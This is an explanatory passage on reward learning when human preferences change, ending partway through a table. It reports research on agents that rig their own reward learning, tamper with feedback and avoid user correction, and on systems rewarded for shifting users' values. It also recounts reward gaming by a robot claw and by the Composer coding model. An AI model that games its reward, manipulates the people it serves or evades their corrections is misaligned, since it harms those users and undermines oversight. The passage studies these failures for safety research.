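In the first, they assume only that she has "no regret" in the long run, meaning that her total regret after T choices is at most f(T), where f grows more slowly than T. For example, if f(T) = √T, she loses at most 10 over 100 meals and at most 100 over 10,000, so the most she can lose on average falls from 0.1 to 0.01 a meal. This allows for almost any way of learning that eventually works.

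Such a learner reveals her best option, and the observer's method is very simple. It guesses that the best dish is whatever she chose last time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its first guess, made before it has seen anything, costs at most 1. Every later guess loses exactly what she lost on the previous meal, and those losses add up to at most f(T). The total error is therefore at most

1 + f(T)

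If she faces several situations, such as lunch and dinner, the observer repeats her last choice in each one, and the number of situations replaces the 1.

The observer can't recover the rest of her reward function. Suppose there are two dishes and Alice orders salad every time. Salad might be worth 1 and fries 0, or both might be worth 0.5. She has no regret either way, so her behaviour is consistent with both. Any estimate must be at least 0.25 away from one of these reward functions, and watching her for longer doesn't lower that minimum. This matters once the salad sells out, because the assistant won't know whether fries are an acceptable substitute or something she dislikes.

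The second model lets the observer infer more. Alice makes Boltzmann choices based on her current estimate of each dish, and her estimates approach the truth over time. The observer can therefore count her choices and invert the Boltzmann rule to estimate how much worse the other dishes are than the best one. Her early experiments distort the count, but their share of it shrinks as she makes more choices. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the average error in the estimated rewards falls towards zero, provided she tries every option and the observer knows β.

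Their bound becomes weak when she rarely picks some option. They conjecture that an observer can learn to predict her eventual choice probabilities with a total error that grows no faster than β√(AT), where A is the number of options, and they conjecture a similar bound for many situations. Neither conjectured bound gets worse when she rarely picks an option. They haven't found a proof, but they showed that one would also limit the error in guessing her best option.

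The second model is probably unrealistic, because it requires Alice to end up with perfect estimates of every dish and still choose noisily, in exactly the Boltzmann pattern.

### When tastes really change

Now suppose that what Alice cares about can change. Recall the assistant that started at 4 to 1 in favour of health over taste, and multiplied or divided those odds by e after each order because it assumed that her values were fixed. After 20 salads, its odds are 4 × e²⁰, or nearly two billion to one. If she then changes her mind and orders only fries, the odds after n orders are

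4 × e²⁰⁻ⁿ

and these don't favour taste until n = 22. After 200 salads, it would take 202 orders of fries.

An assistant that allows for change adds one step to the calculation. Say it thinks there is a 10% chance before each meal that Alice has switched from one aim to the other. If p is its current probability that she favours health, then before the next meal it replaces p with

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)

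and afterwards updates on her order as usual. During the 20 salads, its confidence levels off at 94%, because the possibility of a switch cancels what each further salad adds. Before the next meal, its confidence slips to 85%. One order of fries lowers it to 68%, and a second to 40%. The assistant has changed its mind after two orders instead of 22. Statisticians call this a hidden Markov model, because the thing that changes is hidden and only its effects are visible.

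| Assumed chance of a switch before each meal | Confidence in health after 20 salads | Orders of fries needed to change its mind |
|---|---|---|
| None | almost 100% | 22 |
| 0.1% | 99.94% | 7 |
| 1% | 99.4% | 4 |
| 10% | 94% | 2 |

An assistant that tracks changes faster also raises more false alarms. At β = 1, an Alice who steadily favours health still orders fries 27% of the time, so on average she will order them twice in a row after about 18 meals. An assistant that assumes a 10% chance of a switch will then wrongly conclude that she has changed, but it will correct itself quickly once she goes back to salad. The best setting depends on how often people like Alice change, which the assistant has to estimate from data or assume.

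### Gradual drift and sudden switches

People's tastes seldom flip between two settings. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022) developed dynamic inverse reinforcement learning to study animals whose goals change gradually. As *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) describes it, the method represents an animal's reward as a mixture of a few "goal maps", each of which assigns a reward to every place:

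reward at time t = w₁(t) × map 1 + w₂(t) × map 2 + …

The maps stay the same while the weights change over time. For Alice, one map might score dishes by healthiness and another by taste, and her weight on health might fall from 0.9 to 0.4 over a year. The method assumes that each weight moves in small random steps, so it fits a slow change better than a sudden one.

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning* instead models the animal as pursuing one goal at a time and switching between goals. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) takes the same approach, and learns from the data how much of the animal's recent history affects its next switch. The test data came from ten thirsty mice that explored a dark maze for seven hours, with water available at one spot at most once every 90 seconds. A model with three goals, which looked like seeking water, going home and exploring, predicted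 the mice's moves better than an earlier switching model (a log-likelihood of −0.65 against −0.73, where numbers closer to zero are better).

These results show that modelling goals as switching helps to predict behaviour, but not that the mice's values changed. A mouse that has just drunk and can't drink again for 90 seconds has good reason to go elsewhere. A fixed reward function might describe the same behaviour if the state included thirst and the time since the last drink.

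Letting the reward function change also makes it harder to identify. Even if Alice behaves the same way every day, her rewards could be different each day, as long as each day's reward function subtracts a bonus that the previous day's added. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, therefore look for the explanation with the fewest changes of reward function. Their algorithm finds the longest stretch at the end of the record that a single reward function can explain, then repeats this on what remains until it reaches the beginning. They proved that this gives the fewest possible changes, and that the computation stays manageable as the problem grows.

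They tested it on a grid of 25 squares with 50 time steps and five switches. The algorithm found all five switches when it knew the exact probability of every action. When it had to estimate these probabilities from examples, it needed 8 million runs through the same 50 steps to find all five. It found an average of 3.5 with 1 million runs and only 1.1 with 200,000. The method needs so much data because it estimates separate probabilities for every square at every time step. Alice lives through each evening only once, so an assistant would have to assume much more about how her tastes change. When data were short, the algorithm missed real switches but didn't report false ones.

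Shehab and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of goal maps. The rewards they recovered predicted good routes in a new grid with walls almost as well as the true rewards did, and better than either dynamic IRL or a fixed reward function. The comparison with dynamic IRL somewhat favours their method, because dynamic IRL was too slow to use as many demonstrations. Other methods need more information. In an example from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025), the researchers tell the algorithm when each goal changed, and it infers only what the goals were.

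How well a system tracks a changing reward also depends on how fast it learns. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) analyses an algorithm that updates its estimate with a fixed step size while the true reward jumps at random between several versions. If the jumps are rare compared with the speed of learning, the algorithm in effect faces a constant reward. If the two speeds are similar, its estimate follows the jumps. If the jumps are much faster, it learns only an average of the versions, weighted by how common each is. For example, if Alice wants health by day and pleasure by night, an assistant that updates its estimate of her values over months would learn a compromise that suits her at neither time.

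These guarantees hold in the limit of very small steps, and they require more information than choices provide. Krishnamurthy assumes that the observer sees noisy gradients, which show how the reward would rise or fall if the agent changed its behaviour slightly. An observer might get such data from a machine that learns by following gradients, but not from Alice's orders.

### Giving old judgements less weight

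Developers of language models have a simpler option, which is to count recent judgements more heavily. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapted direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on people's comparisons without first building a separate reward model. They multiply the influence of each comparison by

gᵏ

where k is its age in time steps and g is a number slightly below 1. At g = 0.95, a judgement loses about half its weight in 14 steps.

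For the Alice who ordered salad 300 times and then fries 30 times, a fixed Boltzmann model gave salad an advantage of 2.3. With g = 0.95, the 30 orders of fries have a combined weight of 15.7 and the 300 salads only 4.3, so the model gives fries an advantage of 1.3. It would have begun to favour fries after 14 orders of them, no matter how many salads came before. But a temporary lapse of the same length would have the same effect as a lasting change of mind.

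Son and colleagues derived how fast the method should forget: g = 1 − √(B/(dT)), where T is the number of time steps, d is the number of features that describe an answer, and B is a limit on how far preferences can move in total. With 100 steps, four features and B = 1, g is 0.95. The developer has to know B in advance. Forgetting also increases the amount of data needed. With stable preferences, standard methods need four times as much data to halve their guaranteed loss. Under drift, the guarantee that Son and colleagues proved requires 16 times as much. Their proof covers only a simple class of models.

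The experiments with a language model used datasets built so that preferences changed over time. In one, the preferred answers to opinion questions moved gradually from those typical of Americans to those typical of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. The new method predicted the final preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored time. In other datasets, one reward model supplied the early judgements and a different one supplied the later ones. The new method's lead reached about 20 percentage points when the change was large and came late, because there were then few up-to-date judgements to learn from. Adding the date to each question without otherwise changing the training hardly helped. When preferences were stable, the new method did as well as the standard one.

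In one group of tests, the researchers set g using the date of the change, which a developer would rarely know. None of these datasets included drift in a real person's preferences.

In *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, Islam (2026) used records of real people from a tutoring system for students and three hospital datasets. His method divides each record into segments and learns how people chose in each one. It predicted their decisions better than methods that assume one reward function throughout. But a student's choices may change over a semester because she is getting better at the subject, and a doctor's choices may change because a patient's test results came back. Better predictions therefore don't prove that either of them came to want something different.

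### Changed tastes, changed beliefs or changed skill?

All the methods that track a changing reward attribute changes in a person's behaviour to the reward, although a change in her beliefs or in how well she chooses could produce the same behaviour.

Suppose Alice enjoys fries 2 points more than salad but thinks there is a 50% chance they will harm her, which she would count as a loss of 8 points. Fries are then worth 2 − 0.5 × 8 = −2 points compared with salad, so at β = 1 she orders them 12% of the time. A few months later she orders them half the time.

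| | Loss if fries harm her | Chance she gives to harm | β | Orders fries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8 | 50% | 1 | 12% |
| She cares half as much about her health | 4 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| She thinks harm is half as likely | 8 | 25% | 1 | 50% |
| She has stopped paying attention to the menu | 8 | 50% | 0 | 50% |

Observing more orders from the same menu can't distinguish between the last three rows. The same problem arises when people get better at choosing. If Alice had always valued fries 2 points above salad but at first ordered at random because the app confused her, the share of her orders that were fries would rise from 50% to 88% as she learned to use it. An observer could easily mistake this for a growing preference for fries.

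The assistant can gather more evidence to tell these explanations apart. It could show Alice a reliable test result that puts the chance of harm at 50%. If only her beliefs had changed, she should go back to ordering fries 12% of the time. In the other two cases, she learns nothing new from the result, so her orders should stay the same. To check whether she is paying attention, the assistant could offer two salads, one plainly better by 3 points. An attentive Alice would take the better one 95% of the time, and an inattentive one only half the time. If she cares less about her health, she may also skip her evening walk, whereas a new belief about fries gives her no reason to. The assistant can also ask how risky she thinks fries are, though she may not answer accurately.

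Some researchers have given their systems additional observations of this kind. In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021) wanted to separate what a person likes from an exaggerated fear of losses. In their version of the assistive bandit, the robot also sees what kind of outcome each choice produced, though not how much the person valued it. For Alice, this would be like seeing whether she finished her meal. The robot could then tell that she was avoiding a dish because it was unpredictable.

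In simulations where the riskier option was better, a biased learner's average return was 82.0 without the robot's help and 84.1 with it, compared with 100.4 for an unbiased learner. The improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058), even though the robot knew the exact form and strength of the bias. When the safer option was better, the biased learner did slightly better without the robot's correction.

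Results can provide a measure of skill. A tutoring system, for instance, has students' test scores as well as their choices. Islam found that adding weaker students' records made his method worse unless it also ranked the records by quality, which allowed it to use the weaker records too.

Brain measurements might one day help to check inferred rewards. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a test on mice that wandered freely around an arena. The rewards the method inferred from their movements correlated at about 0.3 with dopamine activity recorded at the same time, which is far too weak to explain individual decisions.

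For now, an assistant would have to rely mostly on showing Alice new information, offering her different choices and asking her questions. Any of these might also change what she believes or likes, so the assistant should record what it showed her, when it showed it, and what she chose.

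## What goes wrong when a machine shapes the evidence it learns from?

Alice chooses only from the dishes her assistant shows her, so the assistant's earlier decisions affect the evidence it later learns from. This can mislead the assistant even when it has nothing to gain from any particular choice she makes. The problem gets worse when the assistant is also trying to score well on the reward function it is learning, because it may then score higher by steering her choices than by serving her.

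### Choosing from what is on the menu

Suppose curry is worth 3 to Alice, salad 2, soup 1 and plain toast 0, and she follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. For a month, the assistant only offers her two menus, soup or toast and salad or curry. She chooses soup over toast 73% of the time but salad over curry only 27% of the time, so an assistant that only counted orders would conclude that she likes soup better than salad. An assistant that takes the menus into account can work out that soup beats toast by 1 and curry beats salad by 1, but it can't compare soup with salad until it offers a menu with a dish from each pair.

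Engineers who build recommender systems call this exposure bias. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) explains that a user who has never picked an item may dislike it or may never have seen it. Krause, Deriyeva and colleagues (2024), in *The Relevance of Item-Co-Exposure For Exposure Bias Mitigation*, measured the effect in an online study where people picked educational courses from menus of four. When the researchers showed five of the 50 courses 3.2 times as often, models that left out the rest of the menu ranked those courses up to 17 places too high. Showing the five courses beside popular or unpopular alternatives shifted their ranks by 8 to 10 places. Models that included the whole menu removed nearly all of both biases. The researchers chose how far to skew the menus, so these figures don't measure how large the bias is in real systems.

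Knowing the menu is most useful if the assistant also knows how people choose from one. Under the Boltzmann rule, a new option reduces every existing option's share of choices by the same proportion. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (Krause and Oosterhuis, 2025) compares this with a rule under which weaker options lose proportionally more. In the paper's example, both rules give the weaker of two items a 12% chance of being chosen. Adding a third item lowers that chance to 9% under the Boltzmann rule and to 5% under the other. In simulations, learning the rule from the data was more reliable than assuming the wrong one. With real course choices, however, Krause and colleagues found no significant difference between the rules they tried.

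Alice may also overlook some of her options. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021), a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she hasn't noticed a cheaper, larger one in dull wrapping. If a robot assumes she saw both packets, it infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

An assistant that is wrong about a person's options can even learn the opposite of what she values. Suppose a restaurant has only fries and deep-fried cheese left, and Alice picks the fries because they are less unhealthy. If the assistant doesn't know about the cheese and thinks she could have had soup or salad, it may conclude that she prefers unhealthy food. In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, mistakes of this kind did about nine times as much harm on average as mistakes in which the assistant's list included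 all the real options plus some unavailable ones. A few very bad cases account for much of that difference. The researchers suggest that designers who are unsure what options people had should assume more rather than fewer.

Exposure bias can also compound, because developers regularly retrain recommender systems on choices that earlier recommendations influenced. In the simulations in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), this retraining made users' behaviour more alike without making them better off.

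What the assistant shows Alice also affects what she learns about herself. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer who has fixed tastes and discovers them from how much she enjoys each bundle of goods. Suppose fries are really worth 4 to Alice and a milkshake 8, but she thinks each is worth 6. If they always arrive together, she expects 12, gets 12 on average, and has no reason to correct either estimate. She would learn fastest by having them separately. Even a seller that doesn't know her tastes can slow her learning by offering combinations she already has often, or speed it up by splitting them. A seller that profits from her mistake therefore has a reason to keep selling the bundle.

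### When feedback becomes a target

An assistant can have a similar interest in what Alice says if her answers determine its reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an early experiment in which researchers trained a robot claw to grasp an object, using the judgements of people who watched from a single camera angle. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it. The training rewarded the claw for the observers' approval, which was easier to get this way than by learning to handle objects.

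Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse the general case of an agent that is still learning its reward function while it acts to maximise it. Let h stand for a complete history of what the agent did and observed, and R for a reward function it might learn. The agent's expected score is

sum over all h and R of P(h) × P(R | h) × R(h)

where P(h) is the probability of the history, P(R | h) is the probability that the agent gives to R after that history, and R(h) is how well the history scores under R. The agent's policy affects which history occurs. The history contains the agent's achievements, which we want it to improve, but it also contains the evidence about which reward function is right. The agent can therefore raise its score by producing evidence for a reward function that is easy to satisfy.

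Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the first answer as final. It is easier to succeed in banking, so the banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1. Whether the child can manipulate this process depends on what the parents would say.

| What the child believes about the parents | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The learning process is |
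|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | uninfluenceable |
| Their answers are independent, and each is equally likely to be either career | 50% | 50% | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | riggable |

A learning process is riggable if the agent's policy can change the reward function it expects to learn, averaged over the possible outcomes, and unriggable if that average stays the same whatever the agent does. The process in the last row of the table is riggable because the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask, so asking a parent teaches the child nothing.

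Uninfluenceability is a stronger condition, which requires that facts about the world that the agent can't control fix the probability of each reward function. The agent can then only discover those facts. When the parents always agree, there is a fact about which career they recommend, and the agent can learn it by asking either of them.

When the parents answer independently, there may be no such fact. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child becomes certain that banking is right after asking the mother, or that medicine is right after asking the father. The conclusion depends on the child's choice, even though the chance of each career is 50% whichever parent the child asks.

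An agent can exploit a process that is unriggable but influenceable. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent should get a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a 50% chance of being selected, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent does best by swapping the functions and losing.

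Armstrong and colleagues also proved that for every unriggable process, an uninfluenceable one leads to the same best behaviour, provided we allow a large enough set of possible worlds. But the equivalent process can involve strange reward functions. For the child with independent parents, it assigns one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function to a world where both parents would say "banker". A designer therefore has to check both that the agent can't influence which reward function it learns and that the reward functions make sense.

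### The child's choice on a grid

The researchers turned the example into a small grid world. The money is one square north of the agent's starting square, the stethoscope is one square south, the father is one square west and the mother is two squares east. The banker reward function gives 10 for reaching the money, the doctor reward function gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 for every step. An agent that hasn't asked either parent weights the two reward functions equally.

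The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct. They compared the standard agent, which adopts the first answer it gets, with a "counterfactual" agent, which pursues whatever the mother would say if asked. In the table, the nominal score is what the standard agent maximises, and the true scores are based on the mother's answer.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Nominal score | True score | Counterfactual agent's true score |
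|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

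In the first case, both agents can predict that the mother will say "banker". The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. The standard agent learns only from answers it has received, so it takes five steps to walk to the mother and back to the money.

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent scores higher by its own measure if it never asks. An answer would commit it to a reward function under which it can earn at most 1. If it doesn't ask, it keeps half the weight on banking, so it scores half of 10 for the money, minus 0.1 for the step, which is 4.9. But it should have fetched the stethoscope, so its true reward is -0.1.

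When all four combinations are equally likely, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. This saves two steps and raises its nominal score from 5.0 to 5.2. But half the time the mother would have disagreed with him, and the agent then scores −0.3, so its true average is only 2.45.

These agents are tiny, so the results don't show how often larger systems would behave this way. They do show that a simple learner can find the flaws in this scoring rule by trial and error. Cursor, which makes coding software, reports a related problem in a commercial product, its coding model Composer. Cursor trains Composer on feedback from live use, and part of the reward came from the edits the model made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the model was editing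 less, and changed the reward function. Composer asked too many questions and the agent on the grid asked too few, but training rewarded both for avoiding an action that could lower their score.

### Paying to get the right answer

The standard agent loses reward by walking to the mother, whichever career is right. It would have scored 0.4 more under both reward functions by going straight to the money. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. A policy does this if some other policy is guaranteed to score higher under every reward function the agent might learn.

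They proved that the best policy for an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. For any riggable process, one can change which reward function each conclusion stands for, leaving the rest of the process unchanged, so that the best policy does make such a sacrifice. A riggable learning process therefore doesn't rule out this loss, and whether it occurs in a particular system depends on the rewards involved.

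An assistant could have the same incentive with Alice. Suppose she always says she wants salad if it asks after lunch, and fries if it asks at eleven at night. The assistant scores 10 for satisfying a wish for fries, which are easy to get, and 1 for satisfying a wish for healthy food. If it is scored on whichever wish she states first, it does best by asking at eleven. Even if it lost a point for serving dinner late, it would score 9 instead of 1. Yet Alice would rather eat on time, whichever dish she wants.

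### Using the answer she would have given

Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy that can make any learning process uninfluenceable. They compare three instructions to an agent:

- Maximise the reward function that someone wrote in this envelope an hour ago. The agent can't change what the envelope says, so this is uninfluenceable.
- Maximise the reward function that will be in the envelope in an hour. The agent can write its own, so this is highly riggable.
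- Maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but doing so tells it nothing about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

To build an agent that follows the third kind of instruction, the designer chooses a default policy, such as staying switched off or going straight to the mother. For each possible world, the agent works out which reward function it would have learned by following the default policy, and treats that function as correct for that world. Its real actions can help it find out which world it is in, but they can't change which reward function is correct in that world.

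The choice of default policy matters a good deal. The counterfactual agent on the grid follows the mother only because its default policy was to walk to her. Similarly, if the default is to ask Alice after lunch, the assistant will aim for salad even if it asks her at eleven. Fixing the default stops the assistant from choosing a convenient time to ask, but it also means that the designer decides which of Alice's answers counts.

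The agent also needs a causal model that can predict what feedback people would give in a situation that never happens. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the agent can learn to predict this if people's feedback is produced the same way in the real and imagined situations. That assumption may be reasonable for a question about tonight's dinner. But after Alice has used the assistant for several years, it would be much harder to say what she would want if she had never had it.

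A counterfactual agent may also ignore a genuine correction if the person would not have made it under the default policy. Suppose the assistant reminds Alice to have a blood test, and the test shows that she can safely eat fried food. Without the assistant, she would not have had the test and would still be asking for salad. The assistant could therefore keep ordering salad even after she tells it the result.

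Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle many details in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as "a parent". This is a serious drawback, because developers often discover a reward function's flaws only by watching how a system trained on it behaves. Cursor, for instance, had to change Composer's reward function after training had begun.

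### Tampering with feedback

Everitt and colleagues study a closely related problem they call feedback tampering, in which an agent inappropriately influences how people train or update its reward function. They group it with wireheading, where the agent directly alters the reward program or its output, because both influence the reward function in undesirable ways. In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the agent's settings mistakenly reward it for rocks. The user corrects the settings if the agent passes by, but the agent can also change them itself by standing on certain squares.

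| Type of agent | What it maximises | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The rewards it receives, under whatever settings apply at the time | Changes the settings to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both |
| Current-reward, allowing for changes | Future results judged by today's settings, knowing that new settings would change its later actions | Leaves the settings alone but avoids the user |
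| Current-reward, ignoring changes | Future results judged by today's settings, planning as if they will always guide its actions | Neither avoids the user nor changes the settings |
| Direct learning | The user's real aim, which it infers from her feedback | Goes to the user, if it knows she is trustworthy, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual | The reward function the user would have set under a safe default policy | Collects diamonds |

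Judging the future by its current settings removes an agent's reason to rewrite them. But if the agent also expects a correction, it has a reason to prevent that correction, since a corrected agent would stop collecting rocks. An assistant like this would have a reason to keep Alice from telling it that her diet has changed. An agent that ignores possible changes has no reason to prevent corrections, but it doesn't prepare for them either. It might push a diamond into a corner while collecting rocks and be unable to get it out after the user corrects the settings.

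The assistance games described earlier use direct learning. Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, a direct-learning agent's only reason to influence the user's feedback is to make it more informative. That is usually what we want, though they note that an agent could also get more information by forcefully interrogating someone.

The designer has to supply a model of how feedback relates to the user's aims, as with other ways of inferring aims from behaviour. The Boltzmann rule may not fit, because feedback that the agent has distorted need not follow it. If the model is wrong, the agent may treat a genuine correction as uninformative.

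Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches. The agent would use an uninfluenceable learning process but plan as if that process will never change. It could then prepare for several things the user might turn out to want, and would have no reason to stop people from replacing the learning process if it went wrong. This partly reconciles uninfluenceable learning with people's need to correct mistakes at run time. The combined approach still requires, among other things, that the agent's reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. That condition would fail if, for example, other people could read the function and reacted to it.

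The analysis is also limited to a fixed task, so it doesn't cover an assistant that can change what Alice cares about. Even if such an assistant knew for certain that its task was to keep her satisfied, and so had no learning process to rig, it could still gain by making her easier to satisfy.

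## When does maximising reward favour changing the person?

An ordinary MDP has only one reward function, so it can't represent whether an assistant satisfied Alice by giving her what she wanted or by changing what she wanted. The Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) of Carroll and colleagues can represent this difference, so we can use it to calculate when changing a person scores higher than serving her as she is.

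### The Dynamic Reward MDP

A DR-MDP has five parts, written ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of situations in the outside world, such as which dishes are available.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could reach. Each one is a θ.
- A is the set of actions. These are the machine's actions, such as ordering a dish or saying something about it.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a leads to situation s′ and cognitive state θ′, starting from s and θ.
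- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that a person in cognitive state θ gives to that step. There is one such function for every θ.

T covers the person as well as the world, so bringing Alice a salad and persuading her that salad is pointless are both actions in the same model. The same step can also be scored with several reward functions, including ones the person doesn't have at the time. For example, Alice's view after lunch on whether the assistant should order her fries at eleven at night may differ from her view at eleven.

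Adding θ to the state would give us a single reward function again, but we would still have to decide whose standards it applies. If the assistant changes Alice's mind during a step, she may judge the step differently under θ′ than under θ. The simplest rule is to use her cognitive state at the start of each step, but someone else could use θ′, or the values she began with. Carroll and colleagues prove that for any rule that scores whole histories, there is an ordinary MDP with the same best policies, provided its state records the history. Someone still has to choose the rule before that MDP can be constructed.

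They call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original values. The payoffs below come from an example in the appendix that has the same mathematical structure.

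| | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his first values | −100 | 10 |
| Bob once influenced | 100 | −100 |

Under Bob's initial values, always showing him the theories scores −300 over three steps, and never showing them scores 30. Under his influenced values, the scores are 300 and −300. No policy is best by both standards, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

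A recommender system trained with reinforcement learning sidesteps the question. Its reward is usually engagement, such as clicks, which depends on the user's cognitive state at the moment of clicking. In effect, it maximises what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward:

sum over all steps t of R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Bob's first values judge only the first attempt to influence him. After that, the influenced Bob does the judging.

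| Steps | Always influence Bob | Never influence Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 |
| 5 | 300 | 50 |

If the interaction lasts three or more steps, the system earns the most reward by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If doing nothing were worth 0 to him instead of 10, the two policies would tie over two steps, and influence would still earn more over three or more. With discounting, influence still earns more in an interaction that never ends, provided the discount factor γ is above 0.55.

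Even if the numbers are right, concluding that Bob is better off assumes that we can add up satisfaction over time and that 100 means the same to both versions of Bob. Carroll and colleagues doubt the second assumption in particular. Even if −100 understates Bob's objection and he rated the first step at −1,000, influencing him would still yield more total reward from the thirteenth step on. He could scale his objection to the length of the interaction, but then the influenced Bob could inflate his own ratings, and neither would have a reason to stop.

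Adding up real-time reward can even favour a change that every version of the person opposes. In another of the paper's examples, someone initially rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Once influenced, they rate inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both versions would rather the system did nothing. Yet over three steps, doing nothing scores 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Influence scores more because it keeps the person in a state where they rate both options higher.

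Bob's payoffs come from an appendix example in which an AI personal trainer can nudge a tired woman, Diana, to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged while she is tired, but is glad of the nudge once she has energy. Many people who object to what happens to Bob would find this acceptable, although the calculation is the same. A high score for influence therefore doesn't show that the influence is wrong. To decide whether it is, we need a view about which of a person's values should count.

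### Measuring influence against doing nothing

To say that a system influenced Alice, we need to know how she would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues use the inaction policy, which does nothing at every step, as the baseline. The natural reward evolution is the probability of each possible sequence of cognitive states under that policy. A policy π influences the person if it changes those probabilities:

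P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction)

An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy influences the person. If at least one optimal policy lets her evolve naturally, there is no incentive in this sense, even if other optimal policies would change her.

Suppose Alice, left to herself, has a 30% chance of caring less about her diet by next year. An assistant that raises that chance to 60% influences her, and so does one that lowers it to 5%, even though the second makes her more likely to stay as she is.

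The definition also counts side effects. Suppose a designer rewards a system only for acting as randomly as possible. The system gains nothing from any particular change in Alice, but if random behaviour happens to change her, the objective still counts as creating an influence incentive. Earlier definitions covered only systems that could score higher by controlling the person's reward function, which would exclude this case. The broader definition is better for predicting what will happen to Alice but less useful for explaining why, because it doesn't distinguish systems that change her by accident from those that manipulate her to score higher.

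### Why a long enough horizon favours influence

Carroll and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a long enough horizon always favours influence. Their theorem covers a finite DR-MDP with two cognitive states in which every action has a certain outcome. The person changes only if the system takes a particular action in a situation it can reach, and she never changes back. Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step over an endless interaction. If

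r̄(some policy after the change) > r̄(best policy that never causes the change)

then, for every sufficiently long horizon, all the best policies cause the change.

The reason is that causing the change takes a limited number of steps, so its cost, C, is also limited. If the system then gains g more per step than it otherwise would, its lead after h further steps is about

g × h − C

which is positive once h is greater than C/g. For example, if Alice finds it irritating to have her health worries soothed, this might cost 50 points of satisfaction. If it then makes her 1 point a day more satisfied, it pays for itself after 50 days. If the gain is only 0.1 points a day, it takes 500 days. A smaller gain just means that the horizon has to be longer.

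Alice's original values have surprisingly little effect on this result. Even if she strongly objects to becoming someone who doesn't care about her health, her objection counts only until she changes. After that, only the new Alice's ratings are added to the total.

The theorem doesn't formally apply to Bob, because he returns to his original values whenever the system does nothing. It also describes the best possible policies, which a real system might never find. If a change made someone harder to please, the theorem's condition would fail, and the theorem would give no reason to expect that change.

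### How the horizon changes the incentive

The theorem seems to be a reason to use short horizons, and some researchers have argued for them. Others have described systems that influence people while looking only one step ahead, or have suggested that a longer horizon removes some kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of lengthening the horizon. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, since some take many steps. It gives influence more time to make up for any reward lost in bringing it about. It also lets the system take account of harm that appears later.

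One of their examples shows all three. Without influence, the system receives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing the person takes two steps, each with a reward of −10. The next step gives a reward of 9, and the reward then falls by 1 per step, eventually below zero.

| Horizon | Total with influence | Total without | Is influence best? |
|---|---|---|---|
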